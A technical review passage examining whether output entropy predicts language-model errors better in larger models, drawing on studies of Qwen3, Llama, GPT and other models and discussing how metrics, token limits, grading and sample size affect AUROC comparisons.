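In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared a training set-up and differed mainly in size. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost all cases.

The results for entropy were less uniform. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question, estimated the entropy over whole answers, and used it to predict whether the model could answer correctly. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, AUROC fell as the models grew. The researchers attribute this to the larger models solving harder problems and often writing many different correct programs. If a model can sort a list with a loop, a recursive function or a library call, its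 answers vary a lot even when they are all correct.

Length may have contributed, because this entropy is a sum over tokens and harder problems tend to need longer programs, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers placed 30 of a model's answers in a single prompt and averaged the loss per token, which largely removes the effect of length, AUROC on HumanEval still fell as models got larger.

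The same paper also tested self-evaluation, in which a model sees its own answer and judges whether it is true or false. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True), and in almost all cases it predicted correctness better in larger models. In one experiment, models of each size judged answers written by models of every size. Larger models were better judges, but answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. A larger model is therefore a better judge, but its own answers are harder to judge. For P(True), the improvement in judging usually outweighed the added difficulty. The HumanEval results suggest that this isn't always so for entropy.

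### Fourteen chat models: accuracy predicts better than size

Comparing models within a single series cannot separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) compared 14 chat models from seven series on five multiple-choice datasets, using two prompt phrasings and almost 600,000 prompts in total. They told the models to reply with only a letter and recorded the highest probability in the distribution from which the model chose that letter, a measure closely related to entropy.

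Average accuracy and average AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. For the 12 open models, whose sizes are public, the correlation between parameter count and AUROC was only 0.58 and barely significant (p = 0.05). Calibration error had no clear correlation with accuracy (−0.21, p = 0.47). More accurate models were better at ranking their errors below their correct answers, but their probabilities were not reliably closer to the true frequencies.

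Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it answered about the same share of questions correctly (58.3% versus 58.6%), and its probabilities were no better at revealing its errors (AUROC 0.694 versus 0.712). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how people can use AI advice, finds nearly the same overall correlation between accuracy and AUROC (0.84) in another collection of models and multiple-choice tasks, although three Llama variants combined low accuracy with high AUROC on one dataset.

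Some of this correlation is expected on multiple-choice tests, because weaker models get a larger share of their correct answers by luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, and half of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Even if its probabilities perfectly separate the answers it knows from its guesses, they cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.75. For a model that knows 80%, the limit is 0.97. AUROC can therefore rise with accuracy even if the model is no better at representing its uncertainty.

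Accuracy also does little to predict AUROC among models of similar quality. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69.0% of the questions correctly, over ten percentage points more than Llama 3 8B, but its AUROC was only 0.616. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had accuracies of 67.2% and 67.3%, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. Among the seven models with accuracies between 56% and 70%, the correlation is about −0.16. Correlations are usually weaker within a narrow range, but a developer choosing between comparable models would be working within such a range.

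Mixtral 8x7B is also the only model in these results with a lower AUROC than a smaller sibling. That sibling, Mistral 7B, had an AUROC of 0.635, although it answered only 56.9% of the questions correctly. In the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi series, AUROC rose with every step up in size, though by less than 0.01 from Yi 6B to Yi 34B.

### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Tao and colleagues make a much larger comparison, covering models from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. They test the models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, with up to ten options each. They use a single prompt to request a short step-by-step explanation, an answer letter and a confidence between 0 and 100. From the same response they obtain three uncertainty scores: token-probability uncertainty, the model's stated confidence, and a second model's judgement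 of how hesitant the wording sounds.

Two features of this design affect the comparison with Plaut and colleagues. The researchers compute token-probability uncertainty over the whole response, including the explanation, rather than over a single letter. They also exclude any response from which their software cannot extract both an answer and a confidence. This removes 17% of responses on average, and as many as 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the smallest models are tested on a selected part of their output.

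Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models generally give more reliable uncertainty estimates, with gains that level off at the top. For token-probability uncertainty, their tables support this only in some families. The AUROC for Llama 3.1 rises from 0.539 at 8B to 0.565 at 70B and 0.615 at 405B. But Qwen3-4B reaches 0.654 with about one hundredth of the parameters of the largest Llama model. Several families move in the opposite direction:

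| Smaller model | Accuracy | AUROC | Larger model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.449 | 0.539 | Llama 3.1-405B | 0.722 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.396 | 0.577 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.663 | 0.669 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.470 | 0.547 | Gemma 2 27B | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.740 | 0.684 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.787 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.601 | 0.676 | GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.646 |
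| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.635 | 0.698 | GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.684 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.723 | 0.724 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.707 |

OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these closed models, but their names and accuracies almost certainly show which are larger. With thousands of questions per model, sampling error in AUROC should be below 0.01, so the gaps of about 0.03 for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are probably real under this prompt. GPT-4.1 nano's lead of 0.014 could be chance. GPT-4.1 mini, the middle model in that family, has the highest AUROC of the three, at 0.727.

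In all five inversions, the larger model is also the more accurate one, so accuracy, like parameter count, fails to predict which model has the stronger link. Accuracy is a better predictor across families. For 37 of the chat models in the tables, excluding base models and those that reason at length before answering, accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of about 0.77. This is close to the 0.83 that Plaut and colleagues found, despite the different benchmark and longer responses.

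Models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ widely in how well entropy predicts their correct answers. Grok-2, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite all answered between 72% and 73% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs are 0.613, 0.615, 0.646, 0.704 and 0.724. The gap between the first and the last is larger than Llama 3.1's entire improvement from 8B to 405B. A very weak link is less likely in a model with high accuracy, but a developer can't use accuracy to tell which of these five models is easiest to monitor.

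Scores for hesitant wording can make a smaller model look better for an irrelevant reason. Their AUROC is 0.763 for Qwen3-0.6B but 0.705 for Qwen3-32B. Tao and colleagues found that small models often did not follow the required format, that the judging model rated such responses as highly uncertain, and that many of them were wrong. The smaller model's higher AUROC therefore comes partly from detecting format errors.

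### The dip at Qwen3-8B

Qwen3's dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, show the effect of size most clearly because they come in six sizes with closely related training. The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary chat mode. The last column measures how often ten additional answers to each question disagree with the original one.

| Model | Accuracy | Token-probability uncertainty | Stated confidence | Disagreement between answers |
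|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.399 | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.529 | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.817 |

For token-probability uncertainty, the rank correlation with size is 0.77. The six models rank in the same order by accuracy as by size, so the rank correlation with accuracy is also 0.77, and it's impossible to tell from this series which of the two matters. With only six models, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

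The rise stops at 8B, where AUROC falls to 0.572, almost the same as for the 0.6B model. A lower-precision copy of Qwen3-8B has an AUROC of 0.571, while the corresponding copies of the 4B and 14B models have 0.652 and 0.699. Each copy generated its own responses, so the low AUROC at 8B is unlikely to be due to an unlucky sample.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also found this inversion between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using different questions, prompts and uncertainty statistics. A fault in one experiment's MATH answers is therefore a less convincing explanation. The finding doesn't show that the link between entropy and correctness is always weak in Qwen3-8B, which did well on other benchmarks.

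Qwen3-8B's errors on MMLU-Pro are not unusually hard to detect with the other two measures. Stated confidence has its highest AUROC of the series at 8B (0.712), and disagreement between answers is about as informative at 8B (0.734) as at 4B (0.735). Something about the token probabilities in the model's responses therefore makes them a poor guide to these errors.

The expected calibration error of token-probability uncertainty falls with each increase in model size, from 0.579 at 0.6B to 0.363 at 8B and 0.149 at 32B. But much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have an average confidence of about 95%, and the 8B model has the lower calibration error only because it answers more questions correctly. Despite their similar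 average confidence, one model's uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from right ones much better than the other's.

### Subtler errors in stronger models

Several researchers have proposed that stronger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are harder to detect. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025), which estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of sampled answers, reports better results for Gemma-2B than Gemma-7B, and for Falcon-11B than Falcon-40B. It suggests that smaller models can appear better at estimating uncertainty because their mistakes are more obvious. The most direct support for this idea is Kadavath and colleagues' experiment in which models judged each other's answers, since it varied which model answered independently of which model judged.

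*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain why its detector, which doesn't use output entropy, worked well for models with 4 and 38 billion parameters but less well for those in between. It suggests that small models make obvious mistakes, medium ones make subtle mistakes, and large ones are right so often that the remaining mistakes stand out. The claim about large models is doubtful for a measure such as AUROC, because having fewer errors doesn't by itself make each one easier to rank. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, where stated confidence and disagreement between answers detect errors as well as they do for the 4B model.

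Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a more formal argument that entropy misses more as models grow. It compares a model's probabilities p_M with those of a stronger model, p_O, and defines their disagreement on a token as δ = log p_M − log p_O. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, δ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average squared disagreement then has two parts:

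E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var(δ)

The disagreement has two parts, and the model's entropy enters only the first. According to Chakrabarti, the second part's share grows from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion, so a growing share of the disagreement is not reflected in the model's entropy.

This is a reason to doubt that scale alone will strengthen the link, but it does not show that the link weakens. Disagreement with a stronger model can concern wording as well as facts, and a larger share does not show how well entropy ranks whole answers. The variance also depends partly on how much log p_M varies between tokens, and software can calculate that variation from the model's own probabilities. The argument therefore applies more to entropy than to statistics of the output distribution in general.

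### A theory of entropy and scale

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study how a different kind of miscalibration changes with scale. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. Log loss is the negative log-likelihood the model assigns to that human text. A model whose entropy is higher than its log loss is less certain when generating text than its log loss warrants.

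Base models usually start close to this balance and then drift above it as a text gets longer. Cao and colleagues explain the drift with a simplified model of error accumulation. A language model occasionally generates a token it saw only once in training. It has learned too little about what follows such a token, so the continuation goes wrong and entropy rises. The size of the drift depends on how often rare tokens come up.

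They assume that word frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. In m tokens of training data, that token appears about m/i^α times, ignoring a constant. The expected count falls to one at a rank of about m^(1/α), so the number of tokens seen exactly once also grows roughly as m^(1/α). Dividing by m gives the probability of generating one of them:

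P(rare token) ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times more data makes rare tokens ten times less likely. With α = 1.1, the exponent is about −0.09, and the same increase only roughly halves their probability. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger dataset keeps introducing new rare tokens.

Cao and colleagues measured α as about 1 for Wikipedia articles and stories, and 1.5 for code. They then tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 0.41 to 72 billion parameters. If developers increase data and parameters in proportion, the same exponents should apply to model size. The fitted exponents were around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code, close to the prediction. The newer families improved somewhat faster than the older ones, which they tentatively attribute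 to changes in training data. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the calibration error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

The theory concerns the average level of entropy, whereas AUROC depends only on how entropy ranks the answers, so the theory doesn't give a law for the link between entropy and correctness. It does give a reason, at least for ordinary text, not to expect entropy to become trustworthy automatically in larger models. But a smooth power law can't explain why Qwen3-8B falls below both its smaller and its larger neighbour.

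The same distinction applies to the "scaling law" in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 21 uncertainty measures on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families and found lower uncertainty in larger models. This is appropriate if the larger models are right more often, but it can also be overconfidence, and average uncertainty doesn't distinguish between the two.

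*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tries to control for accuracy by using only MMLU-Pro questions on which three models, with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters, agree. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), worsened with each increase in size. This is some evidence that larger models are more overconfident when accuracy is equal. However, the evidence comes from only three models, and the paper notes that selecting questions on which they agree probably favours very easy and very hard ones.

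### Newer and larger models

The most informative recent test of size comes from models that answer questions about images. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared three sizes in each of four model generations, using six sets of questions with answers that ranged from a single letter to several sentences. These are the average AUROCs for maximum token entropy:

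| Model generation | 2B | 7–8B | 26–72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Averaged over the four generations, AUROC barely changes with model size, staying between 0.67 and 0.68. It rises with size in both older generations, but in both newer ones the largest model has the lowest or joint-lowest value. Accuracy improved with size and with newer generations, so it doesn't explain the pattern either. Repeated runs typically differed by no more than 0.01, so the decline in Qwen3-VL is unlikely to be sampling noise. Two newer generations are too few to show that recent training methods have weakened the effect of size.

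By contrast, P(True)'s average AUROC rose with model size, from 0.66 at 2B parameters to 0.71 at 7–8B and 0.75 in the largest models. *Grad Detect* (2026), which detects errors from a model's gradients (the signals used to adjust its parameters in training), also reports better detection in larger models in every family it tested. Larger models therefore seem to contain more usable information about their own errors, but token entropy doesn't necessarily reveal more of it.

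A larger, more accurate model can make a monitored system more useful even if its entropy is no better, or slightly worse, as a guide to errors. Seifi and colleagues calculated the share of questions a model could answer if it withheld its most uncertain answers to keep the error rate among the rest at or below 20%. With maximum entropy as the score, this share rose from 22% to 40% between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, although AUROC fell. Accuracy limits this share even when the ranking is perfect. A model that is right 48% of the time could answer at most 60 out of 100 questions, since 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones make an error rate of 20%. At an accuracy of 70%, the limit is 87.5%.

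How well semantic entropy predicts correct answers doesn't reliably follow size either. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested it on trivia questions with five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and found no clear trend. When the researchers sampled repeated answers, the 27B model had an AUROC of 0.636, below the 0.731 of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, the 27B model's AUROC was only 0.383. This apparent sign reversal deserves little weight, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, and a solution to a math problem can share most of its words with the reference and still end in the wrong number.

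*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token entropy was useless in the small models it tested. They tended to reply with a single letter or word and gave each token a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong, so a fixed entropy threshold can't separate the two well. Entropy could still rank the answers usefully even if its averages for right and wrong answers are nearly identical, because AUROC can reflect differences between very small entropies. But the result fits the weak AUROCs of the smallest Qwen3 models.

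Much of the recent evidence on large commercial models concerns stated confidence rather than entropy. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 questions each from MMLU, an older and easier benchmark than MMLU-Pro. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 had an AUROC of 0.708, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.767. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.806, but its successor, Opus 4.7, had 0.792. Newer models generally did well, but the largest or latest model was not always the best.

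*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study with 108 questions per model, also found no steady rise in AUROC with capability. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, but GPT-4.1 nano (0.873) scored higher than both GPT-4.1 mini (0.786) and GPT-5 nano (0.644). With so few questions, a few errors can determine the ranking. One model made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. Having too few errors will become a more common problem as models improve, since a model that is right 99% of the time makes only about 100 errors in 10,000 questions.

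## How measurement choices can create or hide a difference

Qwen3-8B has a weaker entropy–correctness link than Qwen3-4B on MATH and on MMLU-Pro. This gap may not come from the models alone, because AUROC also depends on how they are tested. It can change with the summary statistic, the maximum answer length, the version of the model, the treatment of ungradable answers, the subject of the questions, and chance. Any of these can create a gap between two models that are equally easy to monitor, or hide a real difference.

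### How the choice of statistic can reverse the order of two models

On OlympiadBench, mean entropy has an AUROC of 0.53 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, according to Memoli Buffa and Del Corro. With summed entropy, the figures are 0.86 and 0.80. Mean entropy therefore looks nearly useless for Llama and quite good for Qwen, but summed entropy on the same answers is a better predictor for Llama than for Qwen.

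Monitors that rank whole benchmarks by difficulty have the same problem. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro built some monitors that each use a single statistic, fitting a logistic curve to labelled answers from GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracies for five of their models.

| Model | Mean entropy | Summed entropy | Maximum negative log-likelihood |
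|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Llama 3.1-8B has the lowest value in the first column, Qwen3-8B in the second and GPT-OSS-20B in the third. For Qwen3-8B, summed entropy alone again ranks the benchmarks much better than the full set of entropy statistics did.

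The scale of a statistic can also change how models compare. Mean negative log-likelihood and the geometric mean token probability put a model's answers in the same order of confidence, so they have the same AUROC, but monitors built on them can rank benchmarks differently. This is because the monitor averages fitted probabilities, and a logistic curve fitted to a logarithm has a different shape from one fitted to the probability itself. With mean negative log-likelihood, the rank correlation is slightly higher for the smaller model, at 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B. With the geometric mean, it is much higher for the larger model, at 0.38 for 4B and 0.88 for 12B.

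How well entropy estimates a model's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Across their pairs of model and benchmark, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that AUROC explained less than 6% of the variation in the error of the accuracy estimates. GPT-OSS-20B has some of the worst accuracy estimates, but its summed entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on OlympiadBench.

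The limit of 20 log-probabilities per token seems to have little effect. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recalculated the statistics for Phi-3.5-mini from the full vocabulary, the AUROCs for the mean, maximum, quantiles and sum changed by less than 0.01. They checked only this model, so the limit could still matter for a model with flatter token distributions.

### Sums also measure length

If wrong answers are longer, summed entropy will flag them even when every token in every answer has the same entropy. On OlympiadBench, Llama 3.1-8B's mean entropy predicts correctness at close to chance, so most of the 0.86 score for its summed entropy probably comes from length. Summed entropy can still be useful for monitoring, but counting tokens, which worked well for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, might be just as good.

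Differences in length can also give a wrong answer a lower mean than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a total negative log-likelihood of 20, while a wrong one has 400 tokens and a total of 60. The wrong answer has the higher sum but the lower mean (0.15 against 0.20), because its many predictable tokens dilute the uncertain ones. Something like this may happen in GPT-OSS-20B, whose AUROC on MATH is 0.41 with mean negative log-likelihood and 0.91 with the sum. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it should also affect mean entropy, which has an AUROC of 0.77 on the same answers.

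Correct answers are sometimes longer than wrong ones. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 44 difficult Korean mathematics problems, three times each, and found no detectable difference in length between correct and wrong answers for most models. But GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. If entropy per token is similar in both groups, summed entropy will be higher for correct answers, and length alone will have caused a sign reversal. The evidence for Qwen3-32B is weak because it solved fewer than 15% of the problems, so its average for correct answers rests on fewer than 20 responses. With samples this small, the lack of a detectable difference in most other models is also weak evidence that their correct and wrong answers are similar in length.

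### A token limit and a model that thinks

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro stopped every answer after 2,048 tokens. Suppose a model finishes the easy problems correctly in 900 tokens but is still working on the hard ones when it reaches the limit, so those answers count as wrong. If every token has an entropy of 0.2, the entropies sum to 180 for each finished answer and about 410 for each unfinished one. Summed entropy then has an AUROC of 1, while mean entropy has an AUROC of 0.5. The sum differs only because some answers hit the limit, and the model might have got some of those right with a higher limit.

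Qwen3 models in thinking mode could easily reach this limit. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, which reproduces the developer's advice, recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for most queries, 16 times the limit in the experiment. Thinking mode is also easy to leave on by accident because it is the default in Qwen's sample code for the 32B model, and LM Studio's *qwen3 8b* page lists it as the default for the 8B model.

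Memoli Buffa and Del Corro write only that they used the "instruct-tunes" of each model, with a single user prompt and no system message. They don't say which Qwen3 releases they used or whether thinking mode was on. One 4B release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, supports only non-thinking mode, whereas Qwen3-8B supports both modes. If the experiment paired that release with Qwen3-8B in its default setting, the smaller model answered directly while the larger one wrote long chains of reasoning that the length limit often cut off. The comparison would then be weak evidence about the effect of size. This may be the explanation, but only the original settings or a new run could confirm it.

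The AUROCs fit this explanation only in part. If Qwen3-8B had finished some answers and run out of tokens on others, summed entropy should separate the two groups well, but its AUROC on MATH is only 0.60. If nearly every answer had hit the limit, all would have about the same length, and the sum would add little information beyond the mean. This second case is closer to the actual pattern, since the sum improves on the mean by only 0.03 for Qwen3-8B, compared with more than 0.3 for Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. But it would mean that the grader judged mostly unfinished reasoning. The same pattern could also arise without any cut-offs if length has little to do with correctness in this model.

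Tao and colleagues did keep the variants apart. These are their AUROCs for token-probability uncertainty on MMLU-Pro:

| Variant | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.573 | 0.565 |
| Post-trained, thinking off | 0.654 | 0.572 |
| Post-trained, thinking on | 0.808 | 0.785 |

Turning thinking on raises the figure for Qwen3-8B by 0.21, far more than the gap between the two sizes in any row. Comparing the models in different modes could therefore put the smaller model far ahead (0.808 against 0.572) or the larger one clearly ahead (0.785 against 0.654). The results also suggest that thinking mode doesn't by itself weaken the link between entropy and correctness. If thinking mode contributes to Qwen3-8B's poor result on MATH, the token limit probably does too.

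Numerical precision also varies between experiments, but it seems to matter much less. Plaut and colleagues ran their open models with weights compressed to 4 bits. When Tao and colleagues tested copies of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B compressed with a method called AWQ, AUROC fell by about 0.01 or less.

### Answers that nobody can grade

Some responses contain no recognisable answer. Plaut and colleagues counted these as wrong and set their probability to zero, which ranks them below nearly every correct answer and so raises AUROC. For example, suppose AUROC is 0.60 with 100 ordinary wrong answers, and 20 unusable responses are then added. AUROC becomes (100 × 0.60 + 20 × 1) / 120, or about 0.67. The rule is reasonable for a monitor, because a reply without an answer is useless, but the increase depends on how well the model follows the required format.

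Plaut and colleagues say format problems were rare and affected only weaker models, such as Falcon 7B. Their rule should therefore have made weak models look slightly better. It can't explain why they found higher AUROCs in more accurate models.

Tao and colleagues instead dropped unusable responses, on average 17% of the total. Some came from reasoning models that ran out of tokens before answering. So an overlong response counts as an error in one experiment but is excluded from another.

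Dropping unusable responses can also inflate accuracy. Tao and colleagues give Qwen3-235B's accuracy in thinking mode as 67% in their text and 88% in their tables. They don't explain the difference, but it would arise if about a quarter of the responses were unusable and were counted as wrong for the 67% figure but dropped for the 88% figure.

AUROC was stable across random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's answers as long as each subset contained at least half the questions. This shows that enough responses remained after formatting failures were excluded, but it does not rule out bias, because models don't fail to follow a format at random. If the excluded responses from Qwen3-0.6B were mostly answers to hard questions, the AUROC for the rest could be quite different from the AUROC for all of them.

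Grading mistakes can also distort comparisons, and they affect accurate models most. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro checked 300 of their grader's verdicts, and 97% agreed with human judgement. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 and the grader makes random mistakes on 3% of answers. For a model that gets 500 out of 1,000 questions right, the measured AUROC falls to about 0.83. For a model that gets 900 right, the grader marks 27 correct answers as wrong, which is more than a fifth of all the answers it marks wrong, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.77. Entropy can therefore seem to predict correctness less well in a larger, more accurate model even when it ranks that model's answers just as well.

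### Biology, mathematics and what counts as reasoning

In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested token entropy on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, using Phi-4, Mistral and several sizes of Qwen. They report an AUROC of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, and conclude that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge and works less well when a question requires reasoning. Tao and colleagues conclude the opposite, reporting an AUROC that is on average more than 10% higher for reasoning subjects than for knowledge subjects. They say this holds for all three of their uncertainty measures.

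Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers classify subjects. Sychev and colleagues treat biology as a knowledge subject. Tao and colleagues group it with mathematics, physics and health as a reasoning subject, and contrast this group with law, philosophy, history and psychology. A high AUROC in biology therefore supports both papers' conclusions. Their real disagreement is about mathematics.

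Whether the model writes out its working may explain that conflict. Tao and colleagues' token-probability uncertainty includes the working, so uncertainty about an intermediate equation adds to the score. A model that has to reply with a letter straight away, as in Plaut and colleagues' experiment, produces no working to measure. If it picks an option without doing the calculation, it may be about as uncertain when it is right as when it is wrong. If the entropies that Sychev and colleagues measured come mostly from answers without working, both findings about mathematics could be correct.

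The mix of subjects can also change which model's entropy seems to predict errors better. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* attributes differences between subjects mainly to how much reasoning their questions require, and reports that entropy predicts errors better for Qwen-72B than for Mistral. Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics, while another has 0.62 in both. If biology gets four times the weight of mathematics, the first model has the higher average, 0.69 against 0.62. If the weights are reversed, its average falls to 0.59, below the second model's 0.62.

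### How large a gap chance can produce

In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. It requires only the AUROC itself, A, the number of wrong answers, w, and the number of correct answers, c:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × c) )

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher entropy than one random correct answer. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one wrong answer has higher entropy than two correct ones.

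For a model with 450 correct answers, 50 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 49 × 0.0375 = 1.84 and 449 × 0.0804 = 36.08, which add up to about 38.1. Dividing this sum by 50 × 450 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.041, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.83.

With the same total of 500 answers, split evenly between correct and wrong, the standard error would be only 0.022. Accurate models make few errors, so they need longer tests.

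When two models are tested on separate questions, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each model has a standard error of 0.041, the difference has a standard error of 0.058, and a gap has to reach about 0.11 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using the same questions for both models usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The formula assumes that answers are independent, which repeated attempts at the same problem are not, so eight attempts at one problem provide less information than single attempts at eight problems.

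Plaut and colleagues tested whether each AUROC differs from 0.5, not whether the models' AUROCs differ from each other. For their ten most accurate models, the difference from 0.5 was significant at p < 0.0001 in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. For Falcon 7B, it was significant in only one of ten. Two models can both predict correctness clearly better than chance even if the data can't show which predicts it better.

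### Which inversions survive

The best-supported inversion is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro with thinking off. If each model lost 17% of its responses, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.008, a tenth of the gap. Both models ran in the same mode, and lower-precision copies of them show nearly the same gap. However, the finding covers only one uncertainty score and one prompt. With thinking on, the gap shrinks to 0.023, about two and a half standard errors. The gap between the base models could easily be chance.

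The Qwen3 inversion on MATH is also far too large to be chance. Even if each model had answered only 500 problems and made 50 errors, the gap of 0.38 for maximum entropy would be more than seven standard errors. The smaller model is also well ahead on the mean, the 10% quantile and the sum. The choice of training benchmarks doesn't explain the larger model's poor accuracy estimates either, since the median error across all sets of four is 0.09 for Qwen3-4B and 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. The two models clearly differed in this experiment, but the cause may have been the release or the mode rather than the size. Running both with thinking off and a much higher token limit would help to show which it was.

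GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout's lead over Llama 4 Maverick, both about 0.03, are larger than sampling error would normally produce. But each relies on a single prompt and score, and Tao and colleagues' tables don't show how many responses each model lost. If one model in a pair lost responses to many more hard questions than the other, that might explain a gap of this size.

Mistral 7B's lead of 0.019 over Mixtral 8x7B is less certain. Plaut and colleagues averaged over five datasets and gave TruthfulQA, with 817 questions, the same weight as datasets from which they drew 6,000. A different selection of datasets could plausibly reverse the order. GPT-4.1 nano's lead over GPT-4.1 is even smaller, at 0.014.

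The evidence for inversions in Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 is weak. Which Gemma model does better depends on the statistic and the benchmark. With four training benchmarks, the 12B model has a median error of 0.10, slightly lower than the 4B model's 0.12. The 3B and 8B Ministral models have median errors of 0.09 and 0.10, a difference too small to interpret.

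## Wrong answers given with low entropy

Entropy measures how concentrated a model's probability is, not whether it is concentrated on the correct answer. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% of the probability as the capital of Australia has low entropy, and so does a model that gives "Sydney" 99%. The second model's answer is a low-entropy error, meaning a wrong answer with little or no spread in the output distribution. Measuring entropy more carefully can't detect such an error. Models differ in how many of these errors they make, which is a direct reason entropy predicts mistakes better in some models than in others.

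### When low entropy implies a correct answer

Entropy near zero means that a model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. If the model's probabilities for whole answers were perfectly calibrated, that answer would almost never be wrong. Low-entropy errors are therefore a kind of miscalibration at high confidence.

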